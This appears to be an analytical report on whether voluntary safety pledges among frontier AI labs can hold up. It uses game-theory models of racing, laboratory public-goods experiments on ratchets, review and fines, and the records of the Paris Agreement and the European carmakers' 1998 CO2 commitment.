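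Pledges are higher when the parties are unsure how patient the others are. If B might be in no hurry this year, B might reject A's pledge over even a small cut, so A offers more. In the model, each party then acts as if it put a weight w on the others' interests, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them as much as its own. For similar parties, under plausible assumptions about the uncertainty, w is at most one half. In the paper's simplest example, the pledge is then at most half of what would be best for everyone.

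The AI pledges lack the step that leads to stronger pledges in this model, which is the power to reject a weak one. The Seoul commitments asked each company to publish its own safety framework but didn't let the other signatories reject it as too weak. By this logic, the frameworks should promise little beyond what the companies already intended to do.

Pledges can rise from one round to the next, even without a ratchet, as the parties build capacity. A lab that buys or builds good automated testing tools can do more testing for the same money, so it can promise more at the next review. But it can foresee that its rivals will then expect more from it, which weakens its reason to invest. Harstad calls this a hold-up problem. In the model, the parties make no extra investment in the last period before a new round. Reviewing pledges more often turns new capacity into stronger pledges sooner,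 but gives each party less reason to build that capacity.

Modest pledges are easier to keep because a lab gains less by breaking them. In the simplest version of the model, a pledge of ambition w is self-enforcing if w is no more than 2δ, so a fully ambitious pledge needs a δ of at least 0.50 and a half-ambitious one needs at least 0.25. Modest pledges also attract more participants. The model's coalition has three members at full ambition, because a fourth would rather free ride, and five at half ambition.

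If there are only three serious labs, the ambitious bargain is better under the formula, because all three would join either way. With four or more labs, the modest bargain is better. However, the formula assumes identical parties, and frontier developers differ from one another.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by the economist Li Gan, quantifies how strong the temptation is for an AI lab. It uses an illustrative scenario whose inputs are mostly assumed or taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results show how the incentives interact and are not estimates of real labs' behaviour or of the real danger.

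The model covers three labs during a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks one share of its compute for research into more capable models and keeps to it throughout. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning the prize.

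| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | The number of labs | 3 |
| r | The discount rate: how much less a payoff is worth to a lab for each month it has to wait | 0.25% a month |
| κ (kappa) | How much a head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 a month; a one-year lead multiplies the odds against a rival by about 2.5 |
| π (pi) | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to have at the end, including the businesses they keep anyway | 0.50 |
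| V | The value of a month: how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard of the takeoff | Depends on how fast the labs are going |

A lab considering another month of delay weighs what it gains against what it loses:

1. The gain is a lower risk of catastrophe. If all three labs waited a month, the hazard would fall by V. A lab that waits alone makes only its own research safer, so the hazard falls by V/N, a third of that.
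2. The first loss is r, the cost of being paid a month later.
3. The second loss is a worse chance of the prize. Three level labs each have a one-in-three chance, and falling a month behind costs a lab about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth three times each lab's ordinary business, so this reduces what the lab expects to end up with by 2.5%. In symbols, the loss is κ(N−1)π/N.
4. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying everything by N gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

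With the values in the table, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N−1)π is 7.5%, which add up to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, no lab falls behind and the labs count the whole reduction in hazard. They then accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%.

These percentages measure cumulative hazard, not probability. Starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a cut of 8.3% lowers the chance to about 73%. A racing lab therefore refuses to wait another month unless a month's delay by everyone would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. A common rule would accept the same delay for a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

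The racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, labs put in 0.06% and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

### Why a promise to slow down fails in this model

Suppose the three labs promise one another to keep to the slow pace. At that pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, while each lab requires 8.3%. Each lab therefore gains by speeding up, whatever it has promised, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

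This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the labs choose their research shares once and never respond to one another. The model measures the temptation to break a pledge but leaves out the retaliation that sustains compliance in a repeated game. It therefore shows that a pledge on speed would fail if the labs could not monitor and respond to one another, but not what would happen if they could.

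One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk, but not by much. If it slows to 0.06% and the other two are free to respond as they like, they cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same pace would bring. If the prize were smaller relative to the rivals' ordinary businesses, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

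Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which asks for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The expression Nr + κ(N−1)π does not depend on whether a lab has an auditor, so each lab still requires the same 8.3% before it will wait another month. Gan then supposes that audits raise every lab's safety research from 5% of compute to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, because safer development makes delay less valuable. With the same share of compute for safety research under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

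Audits are still useful, since a fall of 21 percentage points is large. The model also assumes that auditors have no say over speed. An auditor who could delay a training run or a release by objecting would give developers less reason to go fast, but the Accord does not give auditors that power.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the scenario. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put exactly half their compute into research, so the 8.3% follows from that assumed pace. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab requires 1.7% a month, about seven times the common-rule figure instead of 33 times. No value of κ reproduces the assumed pace if that chance is below about 12%, or if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, although for less specific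 questions. The direction of the result is more robust. A lab that bears only part of the danger and might win a prize by hurrying will go faster than the labs would choose together.

### Rivals that can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. The firms face no danger while the more capable of their two AI models is at or below the threshold. Above it, they risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, moving forward together with the threshold.

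A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β) when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard of racing is below this amount, both firms do better by racing and no agreement to pace can last. If the hazard is above (1−g)α, racing forever is not stable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival does not. Between these two thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

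In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, both firms would be better off pacing. Yet a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival committed to racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it continues to race. A believable mutual pledge could help most in this middle range, since each firm wants to pace if the other will.

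In the repeated game, pacing lasts in the middle range because each firm threatens to race if it sees the other stop pacing. But a firm may see only the models that its rival releases. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that cheats can run ahead until the lag ends and its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it has built. This removes one of the repeated game's less realistic assumptions and makes secrecy more damaging. Pacing now lasts only if the lag is below a cutoff.

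The cutoff depends on how dangerous racing is. With a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3 and the example's other numbers, the formula gives a cutoff of 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Firms can therefore tolerate longer secrecy when racing is more dangerous. Above a hazard of 1, no lag breaks the agreement, and below 0.5, even complete openness would not sustain it. The firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers may disagree about whether it is in the range where a pledge can work.

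### What would change the verdict

Fewer rivals would help, as would a smaller prize for being first or a market in which a head start mattered less. The table shows how each change affects the three labs in Gan's scenario.

| Situation | Hazard cut required for another month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
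| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a head start counting half as much | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The formula multiplies the prize's share of the labs' potential gains by the advantage of a head start, so halving either has the same effect. The labs cannot easily make either change by pledge, because customers decide how much to reward the first company to arrive, and competition law limits how far rivals may merge or divide a market.

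Faster detection is easier for the labs to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host, because an outsider who can see unreleased models could shorten or remove the lag. That would help a pledge about speed, but the Accord doesn't contain one. The outsider would also have to tell the rival promptly, and how long reports between labs take is an empirical question.

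Transparency can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that must decide when to stop racing for good. They race only up to a definite limit if each immediately sees the other stop, but both may race until disaster if detection is slow. When the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, however, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Detection must then become faster still before stopping is stable again.

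The labs could also make their pledges conditional on one another. Pledges in Harstad's model are low partly because each party's offer does not depend on what the others do. The paper suggests that conditional offers would be better and more demanding if the parties could secure participation by other means. Some AI developers seem open to this. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

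A pledge of the form "I will slow down if you do" removes a lab's fear of being the only one to comply, but the lab may still be tempted to accept the offer and then secretly speed up. Anthropic's conditional promise faces this difficulty because the company will often not be able to tell whether its rivals meet the condition. If rivals can never find out whether a lab is complying, L has no limit and δ^L shrinks towards zero, so no lab is patient enough for the pledge to enforce itself.

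## What laboratory experiments found about ratchets and review

Game theory doesn't settle how much people will promise when they know they can never lower their promise later. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, mostly with students who play a public goods game for small sums. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot, which pays out equally to everyone, including those who put in nothing. Purely selfish players would give nothing, with or without a ratchet. But many real players are conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, so the rules can change how much they give.

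### One decision a round or five

Gallier and colleagues tested the predictions of their simulations on 368 students, who played in fixed groups of four for five rounds. Each player received 100 units per round, worth about €1.67. Every unit a player put into the pot returned 0.5 units to each of the four members, so the giver lost half a unit overall while the group as a whole gained one.

Suppose three players give 40 and the fourth gives nothing. The pot holds 120 and pays 60 to each player. The three givers finish the round with 100 − 40 + 60 = 120, and the free rider finishes with 100 + 60 = 160. If the fourth player had also given 40, all four would have finished with 140. Free riding therefore earns that player an extra 20 and costs each of the others 20. Each player would finish with 200 if everyone gave everything and with 100 if no one gave anything.

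Half of the groups played under a ratchet, so no member could give less in a round than in the round before. In each half, some groups made one decision a round and others made five. Players with five decisions could give a little, see what the others gave and then add more. They couldn't take anything back within a round, but those without the ratchet started the next round from zero.

| Game | Average contribution, all rounds | Round one | Round five |
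|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no ratchet | 31.5 | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| One decision, ratchet | 28.7 | 20.9 | 35.6 |
| Five decisions, no ratchet | 59.5 | 67.8 | 52.1 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 58.4 | 47.1 | 68.1 |

Players who made five small decisions gave about twice as much as players who made one large decision, with or without the ratchet. The ratchet made no detectable difference to the average amount given. The researchers chose their sample size to detect the effect of how often players decided, and their pilot data suggested that any effect of the ratchet would be too small to show up. The experiment makes a large benefit from the ratchet unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one.

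### What a lone giver stands to lose

The ratchet's two effects roughly cancelled out. Players with a ratchet started much lower, at 20.9 instead of 46.4, but gave more over time, while players without one gave less and less.

The cautious start makes sense because a ratchet increases what a cooperative player can lose. Suppose a player gives 40 and the other three give nothing. The player gets half of the 40 back from the pot and loses 20. Without a ratchet, the player can stop giving in round two and lose nothing more. With a ratchet, the player has to give at least 40 in all five rounds and loses at least 100 if the others never contribute.

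A player who decides five times can give 8 in the first round, stop if nobody follows, and lose only 4. With the ratchet, the same player must give 8 again in every later round and loses 20 in total.

Average giving in round one fell as the lone giver's possible loss rose. It was 67.8 where the possible loss was 4, 46.4 and 47.1 in the two games where it was 20, and 20.9 where it was 100. These four averages fit the explanation well, but they can't prove it.

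After the first round, in the game with one decision and no ratchet, players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17.2 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. These reactions pulled group contributions down because the cuts were larger than the increases. A ratchet still lets players raise their contributions but not cut them.

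In the simulations, average contributions were the same with and without the ratchet if players started at about 41% of what they would have given without it. The real players started at 45%, which is close enough to explain why their averages with and without the ratchet were nearly equal.

The result also depends on the length of the game. By round five, groups with one decision and a ratchet were giving 24.5 units more than groups without a ratchet. If every group had kept giving at that level, the ratchet groups would have given more in total by round six. But players who expected a longer game might have started even lower, because the ratchet would have bound them for more rounds. Players without a ratchet might also have cooperated for longer, since giving in these games often drops sharply towards the end.

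### The ratchet effect

Economists call it a ratchet effect when people hold back because a good performance today will raise what others demand of them tomorrow. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, trace the idea to a 1957 book about Soviet factory managers. They also describe a regulation on Japanese television makers that required sets sold in a future target year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best set on sale in a base year. A study of the market found that manufacturers held back on efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient sets.

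The effect is starker in their own experiment than in the later one. In it, 340 students, again in groups of four, played five separate games of five rounds each. Given the payoffs, a selfish player would give 15 of 100 units in each round, while the group would do best if everybody gave 90. Gallier and Sturm counted giving 15 units as 0% cooperation and giving 90 as 100%.

| Rule | Average cooperation | First round | Last round |
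|---|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 39.8% | 49.4% | 28.7% |
| Never give less than before | 22.3% | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Always give more than before | 20.3% | 10.1% | 30.3% |

In Gallier and Sturm's experiment, the ratchet clearly did harm, and making it stricter didn't help. A ratchet is most useful where cooperation would otherwise collapse. The later experiment found no such harm, probably because contributions without a ratchet fell further there. Converted back into units, those contributions were 11 in the last round, compared with about 36 in Gallier and Sturm's experiment.

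Players became more cautious with experience. Average cooperation fell from 33% in the first game to 18% in the fifth under the ordinary ratchet, and by a smaller proportion, from 47% to 34%, without a ratchet. Under the ratchet, players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated about 7 percentage points less in the next game than players who hadn't. Without a ratchet, this difference was less than one point and could easily have been due to chance.

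Not all experiments with ratchets have had this result. Gallier and Sturm discuss two earlier ones, by Dorsey in 1992 and by Kurzban and colleagues in 2001, in which players could revise their pledges continuously during a round and only the final figure counted. In both, players gave more when they could only raise their pledges. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because those players could raise their pledges in tiny steps while watching the others, and the ratchet ended with the round. The five-decision game without a ratchet had much the same structure, since players could add to their contributions within a round but not withdraw them.

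Together, the experiments support small, binding commitments that expire after a short time. For the three hypothetical labs, this would mean monthly promises on safety testing that lapse unless renewed, instead of annual ones that no lab could ever lower.

Only some commitments can be divided this way. A lab can spend a testing budget month by month or delay a release one week at a time, but it can't divide a promise never to build a certain kind of model, because the first breach may be the only one that matters.

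### A floor under everyone

One possible remedy for the ratchet effect is to reassure cautious players that everyone else will contribute something. In *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) combined a ratchet with a minimum contribution for the whole group. They again found that the ratchet on its own was detrimental. They based the common minimum on what the least willing member would accept. For example, if labs A, B and C were willing to accept minimums of 8%, 6% and 3%, the common minimum would be 3%.

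The minimum made the ratchet work better only when it was binding. If some players gave less than a non-binding minimum, even initially cooperative players reduced their contributions in response. The agreed minimum may have made matters worse in such groups by giving everyone a clear standard for spotting free riders, although the experiment doesn't settle this.

Some related evidence suggests that players give more under a single commitment for the whole group than when each makes an individual pledge. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) found this, according to *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025). But Schmidt and Ockenfels had no comparison group without any commitments.

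The joint AI pledges have nothing quite like a binding floor, since even the "minimum internal standards" due in January 2027 are apparently each company's own.

### Grading a pledge and rejecting one

The results of experiments on review seem to conflict because the reviewers had different powers. In some experiments, players could only express an opinion about each other's pledges, while in others they could stop a weak pledge from taking effect.

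Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested review by opinion. They had 195 students play in groups of five, with 20 chips each. Five of the chips were worth €0.10 each and the other 15 were worth €1 each. Each chip a player gave up paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €20. Above 50, the probability of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group gave all 100.

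The players first proposed a target for the group, then announced individual pledges, then gave their chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), either after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Groups that expected to be graded tended to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but their actual contributions rose much less. The largest increase in contributions was 19%, in the groups that graded each other at the end, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. If grading caused this increase, the benefit was meaningful, because the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. In the other two versions, the increase was too small to distinguish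 from chance.

The timing of a review also affected what it rewarded. When players graded each other before anyone had given a chip, those who pledged more received better grades, because there was nothing else to judge them by. When the grading came at the end, players who had pledged more received worse grades than others who had given the same amount. Rating AI companies' safety frameworks when they are published is closer to the early review, and the experiment suggests that this encourages companies to write impressive frameworks, but not necessarily to follow them.

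In the final review, players graded themselves more favorably than the rest of their group did, with an average grade of 2.4 compared with 3.6 (lower is better). This is a small reason to discount companies' reports about their own conduct.

Free riders did much to lower contributions in these groups, both by giving little themselves and by leading conditional cooperators to cut back in the second stage. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players as free riders if they gave no more than five chips in the first stage. The 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips had one free rider in total, while the six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 each.

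Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, let players veto pledges. Their 310 participants played 20 rounds in pairs and changed partners every round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.75 units to each partner. In the ordinary public goods game, contributions took effect immediately. In the other versions, each player made a pledge, saw their partner's and voted on whether to accept the pair of pledges. If both accepted, the computer carried out the pledges. If either refused, both received a fallback payment.

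In the simplest version, the fallback was the 12 units each player started with. Players gave an average of 5.5 units in this version, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game. Contributions declined over the 20 rounds in the ordinary game, as they usually do, but held steady with the veto.

The veto works partly because refusing a deal lowers a generous player's payoff much less than a mean partner's. Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6. If both accept, the generous player ends up with 13.5 and the other with 19.5. If the generous player refuses, both get 12, so the generous player loses 1.5 and the other loses 7.5. A conditional cooperator can therefore pledge a lot without worrying about being exploited, since they can cancel the pledge by refusing if the partner offers too little.

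In the remaining two versions, each player's fallback payment was randomly set at 6 or 18. In all three versions with a veto, average earnings were about 10% higher than in the ordinary game. But in the two versions where the fallback varied, contributions averaged only 3.5 and 3.3, and Lippert and Tremewan could not show that they were higher than 2.6. Part of the gain in earnings came from pairs who rejected an agreement because both did better without one.

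One of these versions tested, in simplified form, Harstad's idea that uncertainty about the other parties makes pledges more generous. Players learned their fallback payments only after pledging, so each had a reason to pledge generously in case the partner turned out to be hard to please. In theory they should have pledged all 12 units, but they pledged 6.2, less than the 7.6 they pledged when the fallback was fixed and known. Players with a high fallback often accepted poor pledges, apparently out of kindness, and this weakened the incentive to make good ones.

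Review worked better in Lippert and Tremewan's experiment, most likely, it seems, because pledges could be rejected and accepted ones were enforced automatically. But Barrett and Dannenberg's groups were also larger and played the real game only once, after some practice, so a bad grade at the end couldn't affect anything that came later. The AI pledges are more like Barrett and Dannenberg's, because signatories can criticise one another's safety frameworks but not reject them.

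Giving each lab a veto would bring problems that an experiment with pairs can't show. With six companies, one refusal could block an agreement the other five wanted. The threat of a veto also works only if the fallback is worse for the company making the weak pledge, so a lab that would rather have no agreement has little to fear.

### Fines and reputations

Del Ponte and colleagues tested peer evaluation and automatic fines separately and together. Their 371 participants played online in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round, a player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 for each unit unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The probability of disaster was the group's total output divided by 100, squared, so a total of 60 meant a 36% chance. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each and face a 60% risk. The group would do best if each player produced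 19.2 units, with a risk of about a third.

After three ordinary rounds, most groups got additional rules. In the versions with pledges, players set themselves limits on output every three rounds, the group accepted or rejected the limits by majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In the versions with fines, players who joined and then exceeded the limit paid 8 for each extra unit. In the versions with peer evaluation, players raised and lowered each other's reputation scores after every round, and the researchers had a tree planted in the name of the player with the best final score.

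| Rules after round three | Joined the agreement | Pledged less than their usual output | Kept their pledge | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional rules | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Peer evaluation only | – | – | – | 23.2 |
| Pledges | 85% | 33% | 91% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 89% | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 67% | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

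Neither fines nor peer evaluation reduced output. The fines made players more likely to keep their pledges, but more than 90% kept them anyway, mostly because they had pledged so little. Even in the most ambitious version, only a third of the players who joined promised to produce less than they had in the first three rounds.

The fines were large enough that, if all three players had joined and made ambitious pledges, each player would have done best by choosing the output that was best for the group. But a player could avoid every fine by staying out or by setting a generous limit. Companies could avoid penalties in the same two ways if the White House Accord added real penalties but still let each company write its own standards.

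Peer evaluation may even have made the players less ambitious. Without fines, the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33% to 16% when players knew they would be evaluated. The evidence is weak, because the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. There was also little sign that a bad reputation changed behaviour. Players took points away from those who produced a lot, but after Del Ponte and colleagues allowed for the tendency of unusually high output to fall by itself, they found that the high producers didn't cut their output in response.

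The prize, a tree in Indonesia, was modest, and the students were anonymous, so they had no reputation to lose outside the game. But earlier experiments reviewed by Del Ponte and colleagues found broadly similar results. Expressing disapproval had either no effect or a mildly positive one, which tended to fade and was weaker than the effect of financial penalties.

### From students to AI developers

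Some features of the experiments match the situation of frontier AI developers quite well. The groups had two to five members, close to the White House Accord's six signatories. Players made the same choice several times and could respond to what the others had done. Conditional cooperation is also plausible among AI companies, since Anthropic has put a conditional promise in writing and OpenAI matched its rival's pledge on evaluators within a day.

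But the players gave more than selfish people would, and it isn't clear that companies would too. A student who feels guilty about free riding can just give more, while an executive who feels the same way has to persuade a board, investors and colleagues. The case of the Japanese television makers suggests that companies are at least as capable as students of holding back when they expect a target to rise.

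The players also had far better information than AI developers do. The experimenters showed them exactly what the others in their group had given, usually right after each decision. If developer A promises a little more testing every month but learns only once a year what developer B has done, A takes 12 steps without knowing whether B has matched them, and loses most of the advantage of small steps.

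The software enforced the ratchets too, so no player could break one or redefine what counted as a contribution, whereas an AI company can do both. Companies might be less cautious at the start because they know they can get out of a commitment that turns out to be costly. But being able to get out also removes the ratchet's one clear benefit in the experiments, which was that contributions didn't collapse later.

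In most of the experiments the players were identical, whereas AI developers differ in size, wealth and how far ahead they are. Lippert and Tremewan's results give some idea of how such inequality might affect contributions. When a player with a fallback of 18 faced a partner with a fallback of 6 and both knew it, the stronger player gradually learned to contribute less, because the weaker one had a lot to lose by refusing. A leading lab that would do well without an agreement could similarly offer little and expect its rivals to accept.

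The sums were also small. Students in Gallier and colleagues' study earned an average of €13.10, and the catastrophe in Barrett and Dannenberg's game cost €20. The effect of larger stakes is hard to predict. Fear of a real disaster might make companies more careful than students, but the much larger possible profits might make them less so.

The most important missing element is probably a prize for being first. In the public goods games, players earned nothing extra for finishing ahead of the others, and everyone received the same new endowment each round. A student who gave 40 units to a group of free riders lost about 33 cents and then, like the free riders, received another 100 units for the next round. A lab that holds back a model while its rivals carry on is not put back on equal terms with them afterward.

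## What older pledges with targets and peer reporting achieved

Governments and companies have used ratchets, interim targets and peer reporting for decades, with far more at stake than in laboratory experiments. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set dated climate targets and promise that each new target will go further than the last. In 1998 Europe's carmakers promised to cut the carbon dioxide from new cars by a fixed date. American chemical companies and nuclear power operators relied instead on reporting to an association of their peers. The nuclear operators probably achieved the most, but they had a regulator that could shut down their plants.

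### The Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and almost every country joined. Each country writes its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and files a new one every five years. The treaty also has a rule, missing from all the joint AI pledges, that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one.

This ratchet is weaker than it looks. The treaty mostly uses "shall" for legal duties but uses "will" for this rule, and it leaves each country to judge whether its new pledge is a progression. A country that promised a 30% cut by 2030 can satisfy the rule by promising 35% by 2035, even if its existing policies would produce a 40% cut.

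Countries also report on their emissions and progress every two years, and teams of experts review the reports. Every five years, governments hold a global stocktake, in which they compare the combined effect of all the pledges with the treaty's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The stocktake assesses the world as a whole, so it does not single out countries that promise too little. A compliance committee can help a country that falls behind but can't fine it, and any country can leave on a year's notice.

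The first stocktake ended in December 2023, so governments had known for more than a year that they were off course when their next pledges fell due in February 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the 2025 report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 95% of countries missed that deadline. By September, 64 had submitted or announced a pledge. These countries covered most emissions, since 60 of them produced 63% of the global total. Countries may also strengthen an existing pledge at any time, but only 13, which produced less than 1% of emissions, had raised their targets for 2030.

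Every year, UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if countries keep their pledges, and how much if they continue their current policies. The 2024 and 2025 estimates below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 estimates come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| Year of the report | Warming if countries keep their pledges | Warming under current policies |
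|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

With the new pledges, projected warming fell by 0.3°C in 2025, but UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the fall to a change in its methods and expected the United States' withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. A year later the projection was back at 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, blamed the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

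Climate Action Tracker, a separate group of analysts, reached much the same conclusion. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published after the round of pledges had closed, projected 2.6°C of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the round. When a pledge requires less than a country's existing policies would achieve, the analysts ignore the pledge and use the policies.

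The pledges also fall far short of what the treaty's goal requires. If countries kept every pledge, they would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That is between a quarter and a third of the 45% cut needed even for a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and later returns to 1.5°C.

The gap between what countries promise and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow in 2026, mostly because UNEP had removed the American pledge from the total after the United States withdrew, the Mail & Guardian reports. When a party abandons a promise it was not going to keep, the remaining parties look more reliable as a group. Likewise, if lab C left a safety pledge it had been breaking, the share of signatories keeping the pledge would rise without any lab's models becoming safer.

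Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. The slowdown coincides with the Paris Agreement, which may have contributed by giving investors and national politicians a shared direction. But the second period also includes a pandemic and a steep fall in the price of solar power, and we can't observe how emissions would have grown without the treaty.

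Governments will next add up their pledges in 2028. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes that they may have to do so without the latest scientific assessment, because its timing is uncertain.

### The carmakers' 140 grams

The European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission in 1998 that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from 185 in 1995. The Japanese association, JAMA, and the Korean one, KAMA, promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

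On paper, this agreement had nearly everything a ratchet needs. The parties measured a single number with a standard test. They set an interim range of 165–170 grams for ACEA to reach in 2003 and scheduled a major review for that year. The Commission and each association reported jointly on progress every year. At first the associations supplied the data, but from 2002 the official figures came from national governments, and the two sets differed by only about 1%. When the test procedure changed, the Commission corrected the results by 0.7% to keep them comparable with the original target.

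The associations also faced the threat of legislation. In 1999, European governments had asked the Commission to propose it immediately if the monitoring showed that any association would not honour its commitment.

| Average for new cars (grams per kilometre) | 1995 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European makers (target: 140 by 2008) | 185 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
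| Japanese makers (target: 140 by 2009) | 196 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean makers (target: 140 by 2009) | 197 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

The figures from 2003 onwards come from the European Commission's final evaluation, *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). The European makers achieved about 73% of the promised cut and missed their target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers missed theirs by less than 3 grams, helped by a financial crisis that changed what people bought.

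### A warning that came and went

The interim target was a misleading measure of the European makers' progress. They reached the target range in 2000, three years early, and by 2003 their emissions were below it. The European Commission therefore judged them to be "on track" in *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005).

But the interim range was easy to meet. A steady fall from 185 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought the average down to about 157 by 2003, well below the agreement's 165–170. The negotiators had reasonably expected slow progress at first, because new technologies and cleaner fuels take time to reach the market. But the lenient range meant that a carmaker that would reach the 2008 target after a slow start and one that would miss it could both pass the interim test.

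The same 2005 document contained a better warning. The Commission calculated that the European makers now had to cut emissions by 2.8% a year, compared with an average of about 2% over the whole agreement. They had managed about 1.2% in 2003. ACEA had also stopped confirming a closing statement from its previous joint reports, and now promised only its best possible efforts.

Agence Europe's *Car manufacturers doubt they will be able to meet their CO2 emissions* (2003) reported in December 2003 that the manufacturers expected difficulty in meeting the target, though Margot Wallström, the responsible commissioner, remained optimistic. After the 2005 review, an anonymous Commission source predicted an average of 145–148 grams for 2008, which proved too low. According to Just Auto's *Belgium*, the source said the coming failure was common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect"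 to mention.

In February 2007, the European Commission declared in its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* that the voluntary agreement had not succeeded, and it announced legislation. More than three years had passed since the manufacturers voiced their doubts, and the European makers' average had fallen by only 2.8 grams between 2003 and 2006.

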